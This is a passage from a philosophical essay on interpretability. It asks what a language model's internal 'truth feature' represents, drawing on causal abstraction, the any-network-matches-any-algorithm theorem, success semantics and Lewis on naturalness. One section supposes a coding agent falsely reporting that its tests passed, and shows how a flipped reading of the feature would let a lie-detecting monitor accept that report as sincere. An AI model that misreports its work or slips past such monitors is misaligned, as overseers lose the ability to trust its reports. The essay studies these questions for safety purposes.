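An early success involved a task with the same structure as the answer-key example. A small network saw two pairs of objects and had to decide whether both pairs matched or neither did. The natural algorithm has one variable for whether each pair matches. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) recount in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that a search for groups of neurons corresponding to these variables failed, but a rotation was enough to reveal the variables.

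A mapping may score perfectly even if the part of the network it identifies represents something more basic than the variable it is matched to. *Finding Alignments* also reported perfect mappings for lexical entailment, the relation in which one word's meaning implies another's, as "poodle" implies "dog". But the part of the network that seemed to represent entailment could be broken down into parts that represented the individual words. The same could happen with truth. If a swap copied "Paris" and "France" into the base prompt and later layers then computed whether they belonged together, the model's answers would match the algorithm's even though the swapped part represented only a pair of words.

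### Interpretability illusions

In 2024 Makelov and colleagues raised a different objection, which became known as the interpretability illusion. They showed that swapping a subspace can change a network's answer by activating a parallel pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

This can happen in a network with three internal numbers, where the first and third are 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the second is always 0. The network ignores the first number and answers "true" if twice the second plus the third is positive, so in ordinary use its answer depends only on the third. If the base is the false statement (−1, 0, −1) and the source is the true statement (1, 0, 1), swapping along the direction halfway between the first two axes gives (0, 1, −1). The network then answers "true", because 2 × 1 − 1 = 1. The swap succeeds even though the third number still has its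 value for a false statement, because the direction combines the first number, which varies with truth but doesn't affect the answer, with the second, which can affect the answer but is always 0 in ordinary use.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) summarises the exchange that followed. Wu and colleagues replied that such illusions may result from particular ways of evaluating a swap. They also argued, as did Jørgensen and colleagues, that whether these count as illusions depends on how causation is defined. We can accept the direction in the example as a cause of the answer if we want to control the network, but not if we want to know what it ordinarily represents, because its ordinary computation doesn't go through that direction. The paper's own result is more general and concerns the mapping itself.

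### Any network can match any algorithm

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations, or very similar linear mappings, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. A mapping could bend and rearrange the activation space in any way, provided that it works separately on each layer and that we can reverse it. Sutter and colleagues proved that without further restrictions, a network matches every algorithm that solves the same task, as long as five assumptions hold:

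1. The possible inputs can be arranged in a list, even if the list is infinite. This is true of all finite texts.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so no information about the input is lost.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would make the network give it.
4. The network is large enough for the algorithm. It has room for each variable, in the right order, and at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
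5. The network solves the task correctly.

The researchers consider these assumptions reasonable. They prove that, ignoring rounding, the second almost certainly holds for the usual kind of language model with random weights. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice.

The proof constructs a mapping that works like a lookup table. Each input has its own activation, so we can work out from the activation anything we can work out from the input. The mapping encodes the whole activation as a single real number and stores such a number on each new axis. The axis that stands for T therefore contains enough information to determine T, and the spare axes store everything else.

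A swap combines axes from two inputs and usually produces a combination that the network never reaches by itself. The mapping must translate that combination back into an activation, and we can choose which one. By the third assumption, some activations make the network give the algorithm's answer, so we choose one of those. An unused one is always available, because there are only countably many inputs but uncountably many activations that lead to a given answer.

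The theorem therefore covers some strange algorithms. One first computes E, whether a statement has an even number of letters, and then D, whether E matches the statement's truth value. It answers "true" if E and D are the same and "false" if they differ. This always gives the right answer, and under a suitable mapping, part of any network that meets the assumptions corresponds to E. E could also be whether raters would accept the statement, or whether the training text asserts it. With unrestricted mappings, a network that judges statements correctly matches all of these algorithms just as well as it matches the one with a truth variable.

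### Experiments with untrained networks

A proof that such mappings exist may not matter in practice, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn them. They used reversible neural networks, which can represent complicated nonlinear mappings and compute their inverses.

In one experiment, four Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters completed sentences such as "Anna and Tom found a coin. Tom gave it to". The algorithm had a single internal variable for the order in which the names appeared, which determines whether the answer is the first name or the second. When the models' weights were still random, the learned mappings matched the algorithm on 100% of swaps in all four models, although only the two larger models ever learned the task. In the small network that judged pairs of objects, the most complex mapping scored over 80% before any training.

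An untrained model has not learned to work out who gave what to whom. Its random weights only preserve the information in the prompt, and the mapping, itself a trained neural network, does that computation. The score for linear mappings, by contrast, rose roughly in step with the 410-million-parameter model's own ability and came close to 100% only when training was complete.

The most informative experiment used networks that researchers had trained to use a particular algorithm. The task was to evaluate "(p and q) or (q and r)", which is equivalent to "q and (p or r)". Algorithms that follow the two formulas always give the same answers but compute different intermediate variables. The table gives approximate scores for swaps at the layer where the researchers had trained the network to hold those variables.

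| Formula the network was trained to follow | Mapping | Score for "(p and q) or (q and r)" | Score for "q and (p or r)" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p and q) or (q and r) | Linear | 100% | 75% |
| (p and q) or (q and r) | Non-linear | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| q and (p or r) | Linear | 65% | 100% |
| q and (p or r) | Non-linear | 100% | 100% |

By design, half the swaps should change the answer, so a mapping that never changed anything would score about 50%. Linear mappings picked out the right algorithm in both networks, and non-linear ones hardly distinguished between the two. This is good evidence that we can learn little about which variables a network computes from a high score under a flexible mapping. It also offers some support for linear mappings, though only for small networks and a single task.

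The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples or that a learned mapping will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues found both problems. For the task with pairs of objects, they tried an algorithm that stores the first object. The mapping scored about 50% when they trained it on 1.28 million examples. When they trained it on only 1,000, it scored over 99% on those same examples, so it could memorise a small set but not learn the general mapping.

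In the main experiment on the name task, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences, and the results did not separate the trained model from the untrained one. When the researchers tested with entirely different names, they could no longer find a mapping that worked for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the non-linear mapping still worked perfectly and the linear one still did fairly well.

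### Comparison with Putnam's shuffle

Putnam's permutation argument and this theorem have a similar form. Each starts from the desired result, that every sentence stays true or that every swap matches, and then defines a correspondence that produces it. Putnam's argument requires only enough objects in the world, and the theorem requires only enough unused activations in the network.

Lewis could reject the interpretation on which "cat" refers to dogs, because dogs do not cause people to say "cat". The theorem is harder to answer in one respect, because the strange mappings do fit the causal facts about edits. If a researcher makes the edit that such a mapping specifies, the network gives the predicted answer, so we can't exclude these mappings just by requiring content to respect the results of interventions. They also allow rival interpretations of a single internal variable, on which it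 stands for approval or the number of letters instead of truth.

In another respect, the theorem is easier to answer than the argument that shuffles all the objects in the world. That shuffle applies automatically to every new sentence, so no new sentence can expose it. A mapping learned from examples can fail on new inputs, as it did with new names. The complete mapping in the proof would not fail, but writing it down would first require knowing how the algorithm responds to every possible input and swap.

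### Implementation and explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard place the theorem in an older debate about when a physical system implements a computation. In 1988 Putnam argued that if implementation required only a mapping from physical states to computational ones, almost anything would implement almost any computation. The philosopher David Chalmers answered that the parts of the physical system must also have the right causal relations to one another. Sutter and colleagues' result strengthens Putnam's argument, because their mappings satisfy causal requirements of this kind.

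Geiger, Harding and Icard nevertheless accept the minimal notion of implementation, because if a mapping exists, someone who knew it could control the network perfectly in the algorithm's terms, changing one variable while leaving the others alone. But they think a claim of implementation can be true without explaining anything. We usually observe a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to know what it will do in other cases, or after more training, and the task itself is often open-ended. An algorithm explains a system's ability only if it helps with such predictions.

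They illustrate this with a child who is shown two shapes and two faces and can tell whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. If the child follows the general algorithm and can tell "up" from "down", she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If she fails, the brain state we had mapped to "the second pair matches" represents sameness in a limited domain at best. Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite Huang and colleagues, who found that variables located with linear mappings helped to predict how language models would handle new versions of a task.

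They somewhat overstate how hard the strange mappings are to learn. They say that Sutter and colleagues could not learn them even with multi-layered reversible networks, which is true of the algorithm that stores the first object but not of the name task. Their main point still holds, because the mapping for the untrained model failed on new names.

If a mapping for a truth feature has to generalise, one fitted to statements about cities should also work for negations, arithmetic and Spanish vocabulary. A lookup table would fail this test, and a mapping based on the number of letters presumably would too. The text and approval readings would pass as easily as the truth reading, as long as the new statements were uncontroversial. Requiring generalisation therefore rules out the artificial rivals that the theorem creates more easily than it rules out the plausible ones.

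One could instead compare networks without naming an algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, hold that a network can match a proposed algorithm without implementing it. They estimate whether two networks work the same way by comparing their activations across many altered versions of each. On a task where they had built in six different algorithms by hand, pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored much higher than pairs with different ones. But we can't use this method to find out what the shared variables mean. Two networks could get a high score because both represent what raters accept.

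### Harding's conditions and the problem of error

A mapping that generalises still may not show that a feature represents truth, because a representation must also be capable of being wrong. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, combines this requirement with two others. A pattern of activations represents a property in the context of a task if:

1. the activations carry information about the property;
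2. the system uses that information to perform the task;
3. an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Harding takes these conditions from philosophical theories and treats them as building blocks rather than a complete definition. They are useful here because Harding also says how to test each one.

A successful probe is enough to show that the information condition is met. The information that activations carry about truth is the amount by which seeing them reduces our uncertainty about a statement's truth value. If half the statements are true, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. A probe's average loss can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains after seeing the activations, so a probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that they carry at least 0.8 bits.

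To test the second condition, Harding proposes an edit that makes every suitable probe for the property less certain while leaving probes for other properties unchanged. If the system's performance then gets worse, the system uses the information. This test is stricter than ordinary ablation, because an edit that removed information about truth would have to preserve information about what people believe and what texts assert. If probes for truth and for popular belief read almost the same direction, researchers may not find such an edit.

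To test for misrepresentation, a researcher moves the probes' readings towards the correct label and checks whether the output improves. Suppose a model says that 91 is prime and its truth feature is high. The researcher lowers the feature, leaving everything else unchanged, and the model then says that 91 is not prime. On Harding's account, the original high value misrepresented 91.

However, this verdict depends on how the researcher scores the output. The edit improved the output if she scores it by arithmetic, but if she scores it by whether hurried raters would accept it, the edit made it worse and the original value was correct. The test can therefore identify an error about truth only if something else, such as the model's training or its use, makes truth the standard for the task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the misrepresentation condition, arguing that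 neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself.

Causal abstraction makes errors even harder to identify, because an algorithm that reproduces a network's mistakes fits the network better than one that makes none. In the example of 1,000 statements used to illustrate Dretske's theory, the feature was high on all 500 true statements, including 60 that few people believed, and on 40 popular falsehoods. Suppose a researcher uses each statement equally often as the source of a swap, and the network's answer always follows the swapped value.

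| What T stands for in the algorithm | Statements on which T matches the feature | Interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True | 960 | 96% |
| Widely believed | 940 | 94% |
| True or widely believed | 1,000 | 100% |

This is the disjunction problem again, since the feature never makes a mistake according to the algorithm with the perfect score. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge the difficulty. On their definition, the network strictly implements the algorithm that copies its mistakes, so we can say that it misrepresents something only if we prefer an algorithm that fits less well.

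They suggest two reasons for such a preference. The larger system might treat the mistaken responses as errors and tend to correct them, so that the algorithm without mistakes is an ideal towards which the system moves. Or the algorithm without mistakes might be simpler and therefore a better guide to new cases. Simplicity favours "true" over "true or widely believed", but it is less clear that it favours "true" over "asserted by most reliable texts", which might fit the feature just as well and would make different statements count as the feature's errors.

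## Downstream behaviour: content from success in action

We need a standard of correctness to say when a truth feature is wrong. Interchange interventions do not supply one, but an agent's actions might. If the agent acts on a high value of the feature and fails, the feature has presumably misrepresented something, and we may be able to work out what it represents by asking what would have made the action succeed. Philosophers call this approach success semantics.

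### From a chicken to a coding agent

In 1927 the British philosopher Frank Ramsey considered a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful if and only if they are poisonous, so Ramsey suggested that this behaviour amounts to a belief that they are poisonous. *Success semantics* (Nanay 2012) explains how J. T. Whyte extended the idea to all beliefs. In Whyte's version, as in Papineau's theory, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the actions the belief causes will satisfy the agent's desires.

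Suppose a language model works as a coding agent, and its truth feature is high on "This library has a function called load_table". The agent calls the function, but the call fails because the latest version of the library no longer includes it. The old documentation still describes the function, and most programmers would say it exists, but the call could succeed only if the function actually existed. On success semantics, the high value therefore means that the function exists, so the agent had a false belief. This counts against the text and approval readings, on which the feature was correct.

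The answer seems to change with the task. If the agent is taking a quiz that raters mark using the old documentation, it succeeds by saying that the function exists. But actions usually depend on several beliefs, and two false beliefs can cancel out. Here the agent may also believe, wrongly, that the raters will reward only true answers. *Still Unsuccessful* (González de Prado Salas, 2018) gives the example of a traveller who thinks the 4 o'clock train leaves at 5 but catches it because his watch is an hour fast.

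Defenders of success semantics deal with this by comparing many actions, much as we solve simultaneous equations. The same belief combines with different beliefs on different occasions, and its content is whatever condition contributes to success in all of them. The function's existence would help the agent succeed in calling it, recommending it to a colleague who wants working code, or winning a bet on whether it exists, while the raters' approval would help only with the quiz.

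Bets are a traditional way to measure people's beliefs, but Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that they work for language models, which can't receive the money and may not care about it. Tool calls avoid part of this problem because their results affect the task itself. We still have to assume that the agent is trying to complete the task.

### Unforeseen obstacles

The philosopher Robert Brandom objected that true beliefs do not guarantee success. Someone may correctly believe that the cookies are in the cupboard but fail to get them because, unknown to her, it is locked. Similarly, the coding agent might call a function that exists, but the call fails because the network is down.

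Whyte replied that we also act on a belief that nothing will get in our way. When the cupboard is locked, this belief is false, so this is no longer a case of true beliefs leading to failure. Nanay objects that people often act when they think they only have a chance of succeeding, so acting doesn't require such a belief. And if we define the belief as covering whatever else success requires, the theory becomes true by definition.

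Jérôme Dokic and Pascal Engel suggested that the belief might be implicit, since someone who succeeds can conclude that there were no obstacles. González de Prado Salas points out that this helps only when the action succeeds, whereas Brandom's objection concerns failures.

Nanay's own solution is to apply the theory only to the simple mental states that directly guide actions. Ramsey had also excluded beliefs that people express in words. These restrictions would probably exclude a truth feature, since it responds to sentences.

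We could instead ask which condition better explains the agent's successes. Suppose the network fails one time in ten. The agent's calls then succeed 90% of the time when the function exists, and never when only the documentation mentions it. The function's existence explains the successes better than the documentation does, though it doesn't guarantee them. This is enough to choose between the truth reading and the text reading, but it doesn't give us an exact truth condition. "The function exists and the network is working" would predict success perfectly, but it seems wrong to say the feature means that.

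### Swapping beliefs and goals together

A more serious difficulty is that success depends on what the agent wants. Decision theorists usually assume that an agent chooses the action a with the highest expected utility,

EU(a) = Σ p(s) u(a, s),

where s ranges over the possible states of the world, p(s) is the agent's credence (its degree of belief) that s is the actual state, and u(a, s) is the value to the agent of doing a in that state. Suppose we relabel the states in both p and u, so that each state receives the credence and the values that used to belong to another. The sum contains the same terms in a different order, so every action keeps its expected utility and the agent makes the same choices.

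The table applies this to a model asked whether Paris is in France. Achieving its goal is worth 1 and failing is worth 0. The model can also answer "unsure", which is worth 0.6 in either state.

| | Honest interpretation | Deceptive interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that Paris is in France | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Goal | Assert truths | Assert falsehoods |
| Expected utility of "true" | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
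| Expected utility of "false" | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 |
| Expected utility of "unsure" | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The honest and deceptive interpretations of the model both predict the answer "true". They also agree about when the model will hedge, so we can't separate them by giving it more answers to choose from. Steering doesn't help either, because if raising the feature makes the model more willing to say "true", its credence has gone up on the honest interpretation and down on the deceptive one.

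Whyte's principle does not exclude the deceptive interpretation, which flips the reading of the feature and changes the model's goal to match. If the model wants to assert falsehoods, the condition that guarantees success when it answers "true" to "Paris is in France" is that Paris is not in France, so a high value would mean that Paris is not in France.

This matters to anyone who wants to use a truth feature to catch a model lying. Suppose an agent reports that its code has passed all the tests, and the feature is low on that claim. The natural conclusion is that the agent takes its report to be false and is deceiving the user. On the flipped reading, a low value means that the agent takes the report to be true, so a monitor that relied on this reading would accept the report as sincere. It would also flag the agent's statement that Paris is in France as insincere, because the feature is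 high on that statement.

We can restore a single interpretation by determining the agent's goals in some other way, such as from what its training rewarded, as teleosemantics would suggest. Alternatively, we can assume that the agent usually succeeds, which rules out the deceptive interpretation, under which it does not.

The same difficulty affects the approval reading. If a model's answer to hurried raters is that 91 is prime, the cause may be a goal of asserting truths combined with an error about 91, or a goal of winning approval combined with a correct prediction that the raters will accept the answer. These interpretations predict different choices in other situations, so we can test them, but only if we know whether the model's goal stays the same in those situations.

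### Inferring preferences from behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a related result about people. It describes a person by a reward function, which measures what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. We could therefore attribute any preferences to someone if we also attributed a strange enough way of pursuing them.

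One strange planner is −p, which responds to each reward function R as p would respond to −R. The pair (−p, −R) therefore produces exactly the same behaviour as (p, R). In the Paris example, this gives a third interpretation, on which the model's credence is still 0.9 but its utilities have the opposite sign and it always chooses the worst option. The expected utilities of "true", "false" and "unsure" become −0.9, −0.1 and −0.6, so the model still chooses "true". Relabelling the states, by contrast, changes the model's beliefs as well as its goals but leaves it rational.

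Observing more behaviour would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer can predict the person perfectly. They also argue that preferring simple explanations isn't enough, since adding two minus signs barely lengthens a description. Some absurd explanations are simpler than the sensible one, such as that the person wants nothing and would behave the same way whatever they wanted.

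They conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about one another's motives. For a language model, we might assume that it does not choose the option it values least and that training for correct answers did not give it a goal of asserting falsehoods. But the second assumption is much safer for questions about Paris than for situations in which deception would have been rewarded during training.

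### The bubble puzzle

Lewis (1984) sketched another version of the problem, and *Representational Scepticism* (Williams 2016) worked it out in detail. A man called Karl sees banknotes on the far end of a seesaw and hits the near end so that they fly towards him. We would say that Karl wants to be rich and believes he lives in an ordinary world. But he might instead believe that the world is normal only within a few hundred miles of him, and want to be rich in a world like that. Everything he sees and does takes place inside this "bubble", so both interpretations explain his behaviour.

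Williams shows that whether a particular swap works depends on how we think rational agents choose. Suppose Karl gives credence 0.9 to the normal world and 0.1 to the bubble world, and thinks he is equally likely to hit the seesaw or not in each. Hitting it is worth 10 to him in the normal world and −50 in the bubble world, and not hitting it is worth 0 in either. On evidential decision theory, an action's value is the average value of the worlds in which he performs it, weighted by his credence in each given that he performs it. On causal decision theory, the two kinds of world are background conditions that his action cannot affect, so he first weights them by his overall credence in each.

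| Interpretation | Credence in the normal world | Evidential value of hitting | Causal value of hitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 4 | 4 |
| Swap credence and value only between the worlds where he hits it | 0.5 | 4 | −20 |
| Swap everything between the normal and bubble worlds | 0.1 | 4 | 4 |

Lewis suggested the kind of swap in the middle row. It fails on causal decision theory, which Lewis accepted, because Karl would then prefer not to hit the seesaw. The swap in the last row works on both theories and is the same relabelling that turned an honest model into a deceptive one.

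A text-only language model has an unusually small bubble, since everything it receives and produces is text. If Paris were in France in one world and in Belgium in another, but every text the model ever encountered were the same in both, nothing in the model's choices could reveal which world it believes in. The text reading avoids this problem by taking the feature's content to be what the texts assert, which lies within the bubble.

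Tool calls make the bubble larger only if we describe actions by their effects. Williams allows either description, since he leaves open whether a person's immediate actions include distant results or only inner efforts. If the coding agent's action is to run a function, its success depends on something outside the text, but if its action is only to write a command and receive a reply, the whole exchange stays within the bubble. The argument from success against the text reading therefore assumes that we describe the agent's actions by their effects.

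Williams's solution is to add a stronger requirement of rationality, which covers good reasons as well as consistency. In *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2021), he first fixes the contents of perceptions and intentions by their functions, and then holds that the correct interpretation of beliefs and desires is the one that makes the agent most rational. Pautz illustrates the theory with Sally, who dodges a rock. The theory rules out the interpretation that she wants the rock to hit her, thinks it is moving away, and expects it to turn round by magic if she moves. Those beliefs and desires would explain her movement, but she has no good reason for any of them.

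Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, thinks fixed contents for perception are enough. If perception settles what "one metre apart" means, thoughts can inherit that meaning, and Sally can use it to think about things 200 metres away, beyond the range of her senses. He doubts that good reasons help fix content, because we can easily imagine amoral people or people who never learn from experience.

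Chalmers's solution is harder to apply to a model that has no perception apart from text. Williams's solution requires a standard of rationality that fits the agent, and he acknowledges that we don't have one ready for an alien mind. If we apply human standards anyway, they count strongly against the flipped reading, on which a model disbelieves nearly everything its training text supports. They count much less against the text reading, since a model that has repeatedly read that Napoleon was short has good reason to believe it.

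### Four requirements on beliefs

Herrmann and Levinstein combine use in action with three other requirements. They propose that an internal state is belief-like to the extent that it meets all four:

- **Accuracy.** The state is mostly correct on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- **Coherence.** It respects logic, gives the same verdict when we rephrase a statement, and extends to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
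- **Uniformity.** Researchers can read it in the same way across subjects, such as cities, numbers and job applicants.
- **Use.** The model relies on it, in the way an agent relies on its beliefs, to decide what to output.

Requiring accuracy partly makes up for the missing assumption about goals. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this requirement to the principle of charity, on which we can interpret a stranger only by assuming that most of their beliefs about obvious matters are true. Accuracy excludes the flipped reading, but a property such as being true and easy to verify online could still meet the first three requirements. They hope that the fourth, use, will help to narrow the choice.

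They describe a hypothetical test. A model reads that someone is going out in the rain, does not want to get wet, and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A researcher lowers the truth feature on "umbrellas help keep people dry". If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was using the feature. The table shows how this result would bear on each rival.

| Reading | Would the result remove it? | Reason |
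|---|---|---|
| Flipped reading | Only if the model wants to help | A model that wanted the person to get wet could give the same advice |
| Text reading | No | Texts also say that umbrellas keep people dry |
| Approval reading | No | People also accept that umbrellas keep them dry |
| Speaker reading | No | The beliefs of a simulated adviser would guide the adviser's recommendations |
| Output reading | Yes | The model never has to answer "yes" or "true" |

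The model's use of the feature therefore rules out the output reading, unless the decision is itself a verdict on the statement. Ruling out the flipped reading requires a further assumption about the model's goals, a difficulty Herrmann and Levinstein recognise. A model whose goal is to tell the truth and one whose goal is to deceive would both do better with true beliefs but would behave differently, and we don't know enough about how models select their outputs to say which behaviour to expect.

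To test the text and approval readings, researchers need cases like the outdated function, where acting on what people write or accept leads to failure. They also need to know what the agent was trying to achieve.

Goldstein and Levinstein are more optimistic that language models have representations in general. They argue that the models meet the main conditions in several leading theories: their internal states carry information about the world, affect what the models do, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. But they leave open whether models have stable enough dispositions to act to count as having beliefs and desires. They find the models' behaviour in games suggestive but inconclusive. Success semantics depends on the answer, because a model's actions can't satisfy its desires unless it has reasonably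 stable ones.

### Readable states that don't control actions

Success can fix a state's content only if the state guides action, and two studies from 2026 suggest that the states researchers can read often don't guide it. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move around a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They used probes to estimate where the model believed it was and whether it believed it had the key. They estimated how much it valued each position from its choices, assuming that it tended to move towards positions it valued. This is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say we need.

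The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best available move minus that of the move the model made, both calculated from these estimates. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to choose immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned in writing. The model's beliefs had not become easier to read after reasoning, since the probes' accuracy at identifying the model's exact location fell from 34.8% to 13.1% on positions absent from their training data. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but still walked into it.

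The size of the gap is uncertain because the estimated values predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. Some of the gap may therefore come from a poor estimate of the model's values.

Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the model's moves. When they added a sentence endorsing its second choice to its reasoning, it usually switched. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction. Replacing the activations over the last 12 tokens of reasoning with those from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases at the best layer. They caution that the model may still use the information, since the results show only that their edits did not reliably control its moves. They had also chosen the place to edit because they could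 read there how decided the model was, not what it believed about the grid.

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied the realization effect, in which human gamblers tend to take more risks after a loss on paper, which they might still win back, and fewer after a settled loss. In the model Gemma 3 4B, a direction for whether an outcome was settled ranked 91% of new prompt pairs correctly. The researchers then steered along this direction while the model chose a bet of between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change was zero at every steering strength, and the average bet rose by 7 to 15 francs whichever way they steered.

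Walsh and Barkett tested a single direction at one layer and added it only at the last token. They say their result applies to this set-up and is not evidence that steering can never change the model's bets. As with ablation, other parts of a network may carry the same information or compensate for an edit.

They also compared matched prompts, without steering, that differed in whether the outcome was settled. Pairs that differed more along the direction did not tend to differ more in the bets (the correlation was 0.07). This is better evidence that the model was not using the direction to choose its bets, although it might have used it for something else.

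Neither study examined a truth feature. The coding agent's truth feature may well guide its tool calls, but researchers would have to show that it does before using the success or failure of those calls to determine what the feature means.

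## Limits on eligible meanings: naturalness, simplicity and generalisation

Causes, training history, edits and successful actions are all facts about a feature or the network that contains it. To answer Putnam, Lewis proposed a constraint that depends on the candidate referents instead. He argued that some things make better referents than others, however people use the words. If a similar constraint applies to a network's states, we may be able to reject some of the rival readings as poor candidates.

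### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for a puzzle about evidence. In one version, an object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before 2100, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so our past use of the word "green" fits both properties equally well, yet nobody thinks that "green" means grue.

Lewis explains this by saying that some properties are more natural than others. Green things are alike in a way that grue things are not. From most to least natural, he ranks silver things, metal things, green things, grue things and, far below, random assortments of objects. He took the idea that naturalness limits reference from G. H. Merrill, who recommended it to realists but was not one. Merrill treated things as either eligible referents or not, while Lewis made eligibility a matter of degree. For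 Lewis, the correct interpretation strikes the best balance between making most of what we say true and assigning natural referents. "Grue" can still refer to grue things because no more natural property fits the way philosophers use the word.

This counts heavily against global permutations. The shuffle that swaps each cat with a dog makes "cat" refer to dogs, which are as natural a kind as cats, so that change alone doesn't make the interpretation less eligible. But "barks" then applies to those cats whose counterparts bark, and "causes" stands for the contrived relation causes\*. Lewis considers the eligibility of referents across the whole language, so he favours the ordinary interpretation. Putnam could reinterpret the word "eligible" too, but Lewis gives the same answer as he did about causes.

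Lewis did not expect eligibility to single out one meaning in every case. He doubted, for example, that rabbits are much more eligible than undetached parts of rabbits. Eligibility may also fail to single out one of the local rivals, since none of them is as contrived as causes\*.

### Limits on probes and mappings

Interpretability researchers use similar limits. Sutter and colleagues prove that a network matches any algorithm for its task if the mapping between them is unrestricted. This problem is much like Putnam's, and allowing only linear mappings is much like Lewis's response. Researchers also prefer features that occupy few dimensions, and they often regularise their probes by penalising large weights during training.

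These limits apply to the vehicle, the internal structure that represents something, whereas Lewis's applies to the content, which is what the structure represents. A rule that admits only single directions excludes a complicated lookup table, but a single direction could still represent what raters accept rather than what is true.

Regularisation does help to find a vehicle that the network uses. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain why with a simple formula. They divide the activations into directions that vary independently of one another. The weight that a linear regression probe gives to each direction is

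w = c / (s² + λ/n),

where s² is the variance of the activations along the direction, c is their covariance with the property that the probe predicts, n is the number of examples, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, λ is 0, and a tiny variance can produce an enormous weight. The table gives an invented example with 100 examples and a property whose variance is 1.

| Direction | Variance | Covariance with the property | Weight without a penalty | Weight when λ is 10 |
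|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network uses it | 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.195 |
| The network ignores it | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 |

Chance alone would typically give the ignored direction a covariance of about this size. The penalty reduces the ignored direction's weight relative to the direction that matters from 50 times as much to about a twentieth as much.

Emneby and colleagues tested two networks. One was a small transformer that predicted letters from a three-state hidden Markov model, so they could calculate the correct prediction for any belief state. The other was Llama-2-7B, which completed the text "was born in 19" after each of 8,000 names. They copied one person's component along a direction into the activation for another person, then checked whether the predicted decade changed to match the first person's. For comparison, they used distributed alignment search, which chooses a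 direction based on its effects.

| Network | Method | Error in reading the property | Error after the edit | Angle to the distributed alignment search result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Probe without penalty | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Probe with penalty | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | Distributed alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |
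| Llama-2-7B | Probe without penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Probe with penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | Distributed alignment search | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

The probes without a penalty read the property best, but edits along their directions did almost nothing. In Llama, editing along the unpenalised direction left the error at 13.7, the same as with no edit. Testing a probe on new data does not always reveal this problem. On new sequences, the small transformer's unpenalised probe was still about 11 times as accurate as the penalised one, and its direction still had no effect. The penalty also does not simply favour whatever varies most, since the best penalised direction in Llama had little weight on a component with about 6,700 times its own variance.

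Emneby and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty by its effect on the edits, because too strong a penalty made the Llama results worse again. They studied only one language model, and their theory covers probes for continuous quantities, whereas most truth probes use logistic regression. Their formula is still relevant to truth directions, because as the penalty grows, the probe's direction approaches the direction of the covariance between activations and label. For true/false labels, this is the direction of the mean difference. Marks and Tegmark found that mean differences usually steered better than logistic regression, although the mean-difference edits were also longer, which may explain part of the advantage.

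The researchers labelled each person with a true birth year, which is normally also the year that reference works print. The penalised direction is therefore a better vehicle for either content, but none of this settles which one it represents.

### Is truth more natural than its rivals?

To compare truth with its rivals, we need a way to rank properties. Lewis counts the fundamental properties that physics discovers, such as mass and charge, as the most natural. Other properties are less natural the longer the chain of definitions connecting them to the fundamental ones. For example, Dorr and Hawthorne explain in *Naturalness* that Lewis would rank negative charge well above the property of either being negatively charged or belonging to a spoon.

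"True or widely believed" looks like the second of these properties. In the earlier example of 1,000 statements, it fitted the feature perfectly, so on Dretske's theory the feature could never be wrong. On Lewis's theory, a more natural property can be the meaning even if it fits slightly less well, in which case the feature means truth and is wrong about the 40 popular falsehoods.

Truth is harder to compare with "asserted in the training text". One could argue that the latter has arbitrary boundaries that truth lacks, because developers choose which documents to collect, which to filter out and when to stop. The cut-off date plays much the same role as the year 2100 in the definition of grue. "What raters accept" likewise depends on which raters a company hired and how much time they had.

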